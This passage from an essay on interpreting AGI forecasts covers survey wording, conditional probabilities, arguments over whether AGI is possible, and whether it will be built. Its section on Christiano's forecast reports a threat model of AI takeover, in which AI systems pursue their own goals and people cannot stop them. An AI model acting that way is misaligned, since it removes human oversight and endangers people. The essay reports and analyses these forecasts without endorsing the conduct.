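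Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The people asked about full automation had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

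Disruption seems the least likely of these to explain most of the gap, since people would have to fear a very long interruption to add 69 years. Naming a last occupation is a better candidate, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably have it in mind when answering a question about *all* jobs. The two questions differ by only ten years at the 10% level, so the wording distorted estimates of an early arrival much less than it distorted the midpoint.

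The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"), and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities ("when will the chance reach 50%?"). For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 34 years away (about 2057) and the second group put it 17 years away (about 2040). That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift since the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues had no way to tell which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

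These answers are more than three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. They are still good evidence of how wording affects responses, but a newer survey would better show what experts expect now.

### A forecast with a condition attached

One such survey is the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two tests:

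- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Institute asked for the probability that this happens before 2100, and the year in which it happens *if* it does. The median expert gave 80% for the first. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

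The 2050 median therefore assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The Institute's own heading for the result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves this condition for the text below. A reader could easily conclude that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. The figures imply a 40% chance, which is the 50% multiplied by the 80% chance of arrival before 2100, the same calculation as for I. J. Good's forecast.

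A reader who accepts the experts' timing but not their 80% probability can substitute another. The last two columns of this table use assumed probabilities that AGI arrives before 2100.

| AGI arrives | If it arrives before 2100 | With the experts' 80% | With an assumed 50% | With an assumed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 2039 | 25% | 20% | 13% | 24% |
| by 2050 | 50% | 40% | 25% | 48% |
| by 2065 | 75% | 60% | 38% | 71% |
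| before 2100 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 95% |

With the experts' 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Someone who agrees with the experts about timing but gives AGI only a 50% chance this century doesn't reach an overall 50% until the century ends. These results are approximate, because multiplying two group medians doesn't exactly give the median of each person's own product. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it to come late if it does, and should then change the timing as well.

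The panel was forecasting when more than half of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists. A footnote in the Institute's post also describes the threshold differently, as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misread. In an earlier round, the Institute asked what percentage of its panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and at first it presented the answers as probabilities. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks everyone will recognise it if it happens. That panelist would expect the share choosing "rapid" to be close to either 100% or zero, with zero more likely, and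 so could sensibly answer 0% despite thinking rapid progress has a 30% chance. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute revised both its report and the post that announced the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it is about the probability of a single event.

The panel's 2050 is later than the 2047 in Grace and colleagues' survey, but this doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because the two dates aren't directly comparable. The Institute set an easier threshold by leaving out physical work and allowing the machine to cost five times as much as a person. Its date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, and the Institute asked different people.

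### Three statements rewritten

Real statements are usually less complete than survey questions. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "easy calls and hard calls". They treat it as known that AI smarter than people is coming and that it would be deadly. They consider the date a hard call and refuse to predict it, saying that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They point out that the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023.

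That record is a good reason to distrust any single year. But those estimates moved in one direction, which is also a reason to expect AI earlier than forecasters say, and so to give a probability that it arrives in the next ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act soon, and a statement such as "at least 10% within ten years" (an invented figure) would help readers judge how soon without claiming to know the year.

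Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he then defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development and that the real risk is therefore lower, though he thinks it would still be exceptionally high.

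This forecast is about a consequence as well as a date. A takeover requires AI able to carry one out, so the chance of a takeover by November 2029 can't be higher than the chance that such AI exists by then. Christiano must therefore give at least even odds that, at full speed, AI able to overpower humanity will exist within three years. A critic can reject his conclusion by doubting that such AI will exist so soon, or by doubting that it would take over if it did.

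A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. The 10% covers the possibility that developers slow down, but the one-in-three chance applies only if they don't, so dividing the first by the second to get about 30% does not give his estimate of how likely superintelligence would be to take over.

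Journalists left out several of these details. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted the sentence about three years but not the definition of takeover or the condition attached to the coin flip. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the conditions, but the headline omits them, and people who read only the headline may take "next year" to mean 2027 instead of the twelve months after the interview. Wells quoted Christiano at length, but under the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that *many* people would die during a takeover or shortly after it. If we assume "reasonably likely" means 60%, a coin flip on takeover gives a 30% chance of many deaths. Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which is closer to the subtitle,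 but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below half.

The third statement comes from a sceptic. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, meaning significantly less than 0.1%, mainly because of weaknesses in large language models. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, needs no more examples than a person to learn something, and is at least as reliable, adaptable and creative as a person.

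Bouchard also reports being more than 95% confident in the 0.1% figure, but the overall probability has to include the chance that this figure is wrong. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that the true probability would then be 10%. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, six times the stated limit. This is still very low, but anyone who gives a tiny probability should check that it already covers the chance of being mistaken.

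| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano | Bouchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI smarter than people | AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them | AI learns, plans and creates at least as well as a person |
| Date | None, on purpose | November 2029 | 2032 |
| Probability | Not stated, but they write as if it were known to be coming | About 50% | Under 0.1% |
| Conditions | Nobody halts the work (implied) | Development continues as fast as possible | None stated |
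| Left unstated | Any short-run probability; how much smarter the AI must be | The probability if governments slow development; the separate chance that AI able to take over exists | The long-run probability; whether "by 2032" includes 2032 itself |

Christiano and Bouchard use different thresholds, so they could both be right if AI could take over the world while still learning less efficiently than a person. A commenter on Bouchard's essay similarly argued that AI could automate all human labour without learning as efficiently as people. But Bouchard rules this out by adding that only AGI in the essay's sense could plausibly automate all labour or take over the world. With that addition, the two claims contradict each other, since a takeover by November 2029 would require AGI in Bouchard's sense by then. Christiano's condition of full-speed development doesn't remove the contradiction.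 If the chance of takeover at full speed is 50%, the overall chance can stay below 0.1% only if the chance of full-speed development is below 0.2%.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't contradict Bouchard about when AI smarter than people will arrive. If it first appears in 2060, Bouchard's forecast will have come true and nothing they wrote about timing will be false. Bouchard even expects some approach better than language models to come along eventually. But Yudkowsky and Soares insist that nobody knows whether such AI is near, while Bouchard is almost certain that it isn't, so they disagree about how much anyone can know. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Christiano about the consequences. They are convinced that AI smarter than people would kill everyone if anyone built it, whereas he thinks many people might survive a takeover.

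Sometimes a disagreement shrinks once both sides have given a threshold, a date and a probability. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, and Ege Erdil, known for long ones, discussed their forecasts with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They agreed on much more than Patel had expected. They differed mainly on the chance that AI will improve so rapidly that it becomes more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Kokotajlo put above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Both thought that this was not a huge difference, and that either number was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and someone who knew only that date, or only that he had "long timelines", would not have guessed that he saw a one-in-five chance of such AI in little more than two years.

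## Judging whether such a machine can be built at all

Once a prediction has a threshold, a reader can ask whether any machine could reach it. The evidence comes mostly from biology, physics and mathematics, and it changes far more slowly than AI systems do. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI is possible, at a time when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. He admitted that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. None of the premises in his main arguments mentions the AI systems of 2010, so a reader can assess them without knowing how good AI was then or is now.

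### The brain as a working example

The simplest argument that AGI is possible has three premises:

1. A human brain can do every cognitive task that people can do.
2. The brain is a physical object that obeys the laws of physics.
3. If one physical object can do something, people could in principle build another that does it too.

Someone who believes that a nonphysical soul does part of the thinking will reject the first premise. For everyone else, the third premise is the doubtful one, because something can be possible "in principle" even if nobody knows how to build it. A rainforest, for example, is a physical object, but nobody knows how to build one from raw materials. So the brain is strong evidence that no law of nature prevents AGI, but weak evidence that continued research can achieve it. The brain is also not an example of superintelligence, which would have to be far better than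 the best human brains.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers goes further in his emulation argument by describing a way to build the machine, which is to emulate a brain. This means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior.

1. The brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
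3. If they emulate it, the result will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.

Chalmers concludes that people will build human-level AI unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. He adds "before long", meaning within centuries, to his second premise and to the conclusion. That is a claim about timing, and the argument that such AI is possible works without it.

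The claim that the brain is a machine fits what biologists know about every other organ. Anyone who denies it has to hold that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and that nobody could reproduce those effects. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

The capacity to emulate a brain is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give estimates of the computation needed to simulate one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 calculations per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and a still more detailed one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as that. For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to between 10¹⁴ and 10²¹ calculations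 per second. The Japanese K computer, which they called the most powerful in the world, could do 10¹⁶. If the simple model is good enough, computers have been fast enough for years, and the obstacles are measuring a brain's connections and knowing what to simulate.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the last premise because an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers answers by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That is the right measure for judging forecasts, because their thresholds nearly always concern what a system can do. A mindless machine that could do any cognitive task as well as a person would still be AGI. Searle's view that intelligence is a product of biology therefore rules out AGI only if it means that non-living things cannot behave intelligently.

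### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". An opponent has to deny this, and could do so by saying that evolution had supernatural help, that it took a history too complicated to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck.

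One version of the argument is that with enough computing power, people could create intelligence through a brute-force search like evolution. To work out how much power this would take, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in all the animals alive at one time, and allowed a billion years for the history of nervous systems. At 1,000 calculations per second for each neuron, a computer that reran this history in one year would have to do 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷, calculations per second. Allowing for simpler or more detailed neurons gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. A machine a million times faster than the K computer would still be a billion times too slow for the lowest estimate.

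Engineers could avoid much of the work that evolution did. They have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They could also select directly for reasoning, whereas much of evolution went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing among these. They doubt that the savings would be enough. A simplified search might also leave out something that evolution needed, and then it would find nothing however long it ran. The estimate is only weak evidence against AGI, because people may find a method that needs far less computation, but "enough computing power" isn't a reason to expect AGI by any particular date.

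#### The selection effect

The more general version of the argument is that intelligence can't be very hard to design, because evolution, a blind process, produced it. This assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, which we can't infer from its having evolved on Earth. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they would find that it had evolved on their planet however unlikely that was. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence, anyone wondering about the odds would live on one of those planets.

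How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this setup, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

- Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of it if the coin landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.
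- The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is itself evidence that many observers exist. Before you saw your room number, this made tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then cancels that advantage, and the odds are even.

If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains many more observers like us. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should therefore be almost certain that intelligence isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve, so the selection effect isn't a problem for them. But the assumption also has consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the selection-effect objection succeeds, because every evolved observer sees that intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or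 hard, and so the observation isn't evidence for either.

Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but they need not find that parts of it evolved several times, so repeated evolution is evidence about how hard those parts are to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems is therefore probably not very hard. But neurons themselves may have evolved by luck, since they evolved only once, and octopus brains may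 work in a way that could never lead to human-level thought.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence arises at some point, the chance that it arises in the first 4.4 billion, as on Earth, is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven hard steps but only about 1 in 70,000 for fifty, so a history with dozens of hard steps is unlikely. The model also suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

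A few hard steps could still be extremely improbable, and this method can't show how improbable. Carter thought intelligent life was probably rare. If it usually appeared quickly, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier than it did, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to the lifetime of a planet, so the typical time is probably much longer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the Self-Sampling Assumption the evidence gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support to the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

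The selection effect weakens only the inference from evolution. However unlikely evolution was to produce human brains, they exist, and researchers can study and try to copy them.

### Beyond human level

People who predict superintelligence have more to prove. Chalmers points out that making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent, though people might run emulations faster, link many together or modify them. He expects AI made by other methods, such as machine learning, to be easier to improve. Anyone who denies that machines could surpass us would have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at or near the limit of what is possible or of what humans can create, which he finds implausible.

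For machines far beyond human level, he relies on the idea that each generation of AI will design a better one. This works only if more intelligent designers are correspondingly better at designing intelligence. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Such diminishing returns would make it reasonable to give superintelligence a lower long-run probability than AGI, but they would not show that it is impossible, because people could still find another way to build it.

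### Skill, Gödel's theorem and complex systems

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, based his argument on how people exercise skills. A good driver sees what to do without consulting rules, because they have long practice, a body and needs. Dreyfus argued that programmers could never write this background down as a list of facts and rules. To apply any fact, a program would need to know when it was relevant, which would take further facts, and so on without end.

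This was a strong criticism of the AI of that time, which consisted mostly of hand-written rules, but it is much weaker against machines in general. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without explicit symbols, as a neural network does, and engineers can build neural networks. Dreyfus may still be right about the body, but then the remedy is to build a robot that learns by acting in the world.

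The physicist Roger Penrose based his argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal proof rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that cannot be proved with those rules. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true. If their reasoning followed an algorithm they could recognise as sound, he reasoned, they could see the truth of a statement that the algorithm could not prove, which is a contradiction. He concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation, and he suggested that the brain uses some quantum process that no computer can simulate.

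The usual reply is that Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent. Mathematicians can't always tell whether a set of rules is consistent, and might be unable to tell for a system as complicated as their own minds. They also make mistakes, so their reasoning may not be consistent. The argument would rule out a computer that reasons exactly like a perfectly reliable mathematician, but not one as good as real mathematicians. Even if Penrose is right, the brain is a physical system, as Chalmers observes, so people might one day build a machine that uses the same quantum process.

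Jobst Landgrebe, who has built AI systems for businesses, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) on the theory of complex systems. A computer can only execute mathematical models. Like the weather, they argue, the brain and nervous system form a complex system whose behaviour depends on its surroundings and whose workings keep changing. Nobody can write a model that predicts such a system accurately, so no computer can run one. Machine learning doesn't help, in their view, because past behaviour is not a representative sample of what a constantly changing system will do next.

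Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular person will say next month. But a machine doesn't need to do that to be as capable as a person, any more than one person needs to predict another. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, yet their models produce realistic weather for that season. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine can't be intelligent without matching an existing brain, and the difficulty of modelling brains doesn't establish that.

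### The proof that learning from people is intractable

A more recent argument takes the form of a mathematical proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine could in principle reproduce it, but argues that no one could build such a machine in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to new situations as a human might. She only has to succeed with some modest probability, and the program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that doesn't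 shrink too fast as *n* grows, such as 1/*n*². If half the possible responses were human-like and situations were 100 digits long, a program with that margin would be right 50.01% of the time.

The proof that no efficient method can do even this goes as follows:

1. In a known puzzle, someone gets a supply of labelled examples and a promise: either a short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to find out which is the case.
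2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this puzzle NP-hard. Computer scientists widely believe, though they have not proved, that no efficient method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could run it several times on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting programs on fresh ones.
4. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, none would. This would solve the puzzle efficiently.
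5. Since no efficient method can solve the puzzle, no such learning method exists.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that resemble human minds only until someone tests them rigorously. On this view, claims that AGI is inevitable in the near future are false.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the third step. The examples in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources designed to be unlearnable. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore work well on people and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. If her method has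 to work on every source, the proof is sound, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted for decades.

Guerzhoy also shows that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to human behaviour. If the proof worked, one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and prove that no efficient method can learn to label the photographs. But neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

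Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains parts that no machine can learn. For example, people can carry out the steps of a cipher by hand, and a learner who saw only the results could not work out the method. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for such calculations, and that learning the method may become easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved that it is or isn't.

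Even a repaired proof would still have two limits. First, it would show how fast the effort grows as situations become more complex, but not how complex they must be before the effort becomes impractical, and people themselves only deal with situations of limited complexity. Second, Dr. Ingenia has only examples of behaviour to work from. A team with a detailed brain scan would have information that she lacks, so the proof would not rule out emulation. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore go beyond their theorem when they conclude that remaking human-level minds is infeasible in general.

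### Which machines each objection would rule out

Arguments against AGI often share the conclusion "machines will never think", but they differ widely in what they would exclude.

| Objection | Would rule out, if sound | Would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Something nonphysical steers the brain, and nobody can reproduce it | Any machine | Nothing |
| Penrose | Digital computers | Machines that use the same physical process as the brain |
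| Landgrebe and Smith | Digital computers | Artificial systems that don't run a mathematical model, such as grown nerve tissue |
| Dreyfus | Programs made of explicit rules, and perhaps machines without bodies | Neural networks, especially in robots |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Learning from examples of human behaviour | Emulation, and other methods that use different information |
| Searle and Block | Machines with minds | Machines that can do whatever people can do |

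An objection refutes the open-ended prediction that people will build AGI some day only if it rules out every kind of machine. Objections to digital computers would refute it only if the prediction specified a digital computer, and few predictions do. Those objections still matter for the long-run probability, since digital computers are the only machines that anyone has seriously tried to make intelligent. An objection to present training methods, even if correct, might mean only that researchers need a different method.

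A reader can turn this into a rough estimate. Suppose they see a 3% chance that a sound objection rules out every kind of machine. If none does, they see a 10% chance that a sound objection rules out all digital computers, and in that case a 50% chance that some other kind of machine would work. The probability that AGI is possible is then 0.97 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5), or about 92%. These numbers are only an illustration, but no step in the calculation depends on the reader's opinion of language models.

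AI systems can settle some of these disputes, but only by showing that a task is possible. A single machine that does a task refutes the claim that no machine ever could. The first good image classifiers would have refuted such a claim about classifying photographs, and AI systems that prove theorems mathematicians had tried and failed to prove refute the claim that a computer can't do original mathematics. They don't refute Penrose's claim that computers can't *understand* mathematics, which is about minds as much as abilities. Success at one task also doesn't show that a machine could do every other task.

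A machine's failure at a task shows only that this machine, built and trained in this way, can't do it. Showing that no machine ever could requires an argument that covers every possible design, such as one based on a law of physics or a valid theorem. A long series of failures with many different designs is still relevant evidence, and Chalmers thought that the history of disappointed optimism in AI should change people's beliefs significantly. But these failures are evidence that the task is difficult, which may only mean that it will take longer.

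## Judging whether it will be built if it can be

Someone convinced that AGI is possible still has to estimate the chance that anyone builds it. That chance depends more on money, rivalry and law than on physics, and people can deliberately change it.

### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is the best-known attempt to get from "possible" to "will exist". In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless work on science and technology effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

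Bostrom uses "technology" to include techniques and institutions as well as machines. In his view, funding decisions affect the order in which people obtain capabilities but not which ones they eventually obtain. If governments neglect a capability, people will reach it later by an indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture therefore helps predict whether a technology will eventually be built, but not when. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to predicting a journey, where it may be hard to know where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to know that she will have arrived after five.

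He admits the conjecture could be false. A capability could be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort, or people could be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues. Someone can also accept the conjecture but doubt that research will continue, as the conjecture requires, because a catastrophe could end it for good.

The condition would still hold under a ban on AI research alone, because it concerns science and technology as a whole. If such a ban lasted forever while other research went on, the conjecture would be false. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no such ban lasts.

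The conjecture is also about capabilities, whereas predictions about AGI are about a machine. Governments might learn how to build AGI and decide not to, much as Japan could probably build nuclear weapons within a few years but has chosen not to. Or thousands of specialised programs might together do every kind of intellectual work, without any single system meeting a given threshold for AGI. In either case, the conjecture could be true even if the prediction was false.

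### Why somebody would probably build it

The motives for building AGI are unusually strong. A company that owned it could sell nearly every kind of office work, and an army with it could plan, spy and design weapons faster than its rivals. Fisher and Severini recount that Vernor Vinge added competition to his argument for the singularity in a 1993 paper for NASA, where he expected people to do anything to be first.

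The number of developers matters too. Suppose ten organisations are able to build AGI and each has a 70% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But their decisions aren't independent, because many would stop if they were sure that the others would, and an enforceable treaty could make all ten stop together. The number of developers is therefore a strong reason to doubt that companies acting voluntarily and separately will prevent AGI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a rule binding all of them would.

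As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to develop AI. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said that researchers had the basic insights behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make much use of them. Once computing became cheap, he said, any PhD student could experiment, so if the people who made the breakthroughs had missed them, somebody else would probably have made them soon afterwards. If the cost of computing halves every two years, for example, a project that needs $1 billion of computing today will need about $1 million of it in 20 years.

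People have also often made the same invention separately at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. The list is good evidence that inventions seldom depend on one person, but poor evidence that nobody can prevent them, because it includes only things that were invented, and hardly anyone had been trying to stop those.

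### Dafoe on technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on it, says that from the 1960s to the 1980s writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as an independent force. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied inventions in detail and found people with rival ideas making choices. The design of the bicycle, for instance, was not fixed in advance. The constructivists came to regard determinism as a position that no serious person held.

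Dafoe thinks both groups saw something real. Researchers who study individual decisions tend to conclude that individuals matter, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that no individual seems able to change. He thinks these trends are real but still need a mechanism to explain them, and he compares the researchers who find them to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but has no idea how the Moon could pull on water.

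He proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism. A group can decline a new technology until another group adopts it and gains an advantage. The first group then has to adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the second.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. He says they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe exaggerates when he says Japan lost firearms technology, since farmers went on using guns against wild animals and many lords kept stocks. But he is right that Japan could safely fall behind only until a stronger power arrived.

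Japan had made its choice alone, however, and Perry came from a country that hadn't. A worldwide agreement on AI would leave no outsiders, so competition would undermine it only if somebody cheated or withdrew. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot, and that with enough global coordination people could limit their use of AI to what was safe. His theory is a good reason to expect a world of rival powers to build AGI if it can. It doesn't show that AGI is unstoppable, because the pressure to build it comes from rivalry, which people can sometimes limit.

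### Technologies that people have held back

Biologists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. National bans on human cloning have held partly because people have so little to gain from breaking them. Most attempts at cloning fail, the survivors may be unhealthy, infertile couples have better options, and a country with clones would have no advantage over one without. By contrast, companies and armies badly want AI.

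Public disgust also protected the ban on cloning, and a disaster could turn people against AI in a similar way. But even a strong taboo can fail when breaking it takes only a small team. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court later sent him to prison.

Biological weapons are a closer match, because armies did want them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and in 1972 countries began signing a treaty that bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. Giving them up was fairly easy for the Americans, who already had nuclear weapons and did not want weaker countries to copy a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which it could do because the treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

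This precedent is mostly discouraging for AI. No existing weapon would let a great power feel safe without AGI if its rival might have it, and each would suspect the other of cheating. But AI should be easier to police in one respect, because training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. Inspectors could find these data centres more easily than a few fermenters in a vaccine factory. That advantage will shrink if the necessary computing gets cheaper.

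Supersonic airliners disappeared mainly for commercial reasons. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel to save a few hours, and several countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise. AGI could go unbuilt for similar reasons if the last steps towards it cost far more than they earned, while cheaper and narrower systems did most of what customers wanted. But interest in supersonic travel has since returned, and in 2025 a start-up that hopes to build a new airliner flew a small supersonic test aircraft.

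All these cases are recent, which limits what critics of inevitability can infer from them. Suppose there were a 2% chance every year that somebody would clone a person. The chance of no clone in the thirty years since Dolly would then be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the record is consistent with human cloning merely being delayed. It can't refute Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline, but it does refute the claim that people build everything as soon as they can, and it suggests that a few decades of restraint are achievable.

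### Does talk of inevitability make AGI more likely?

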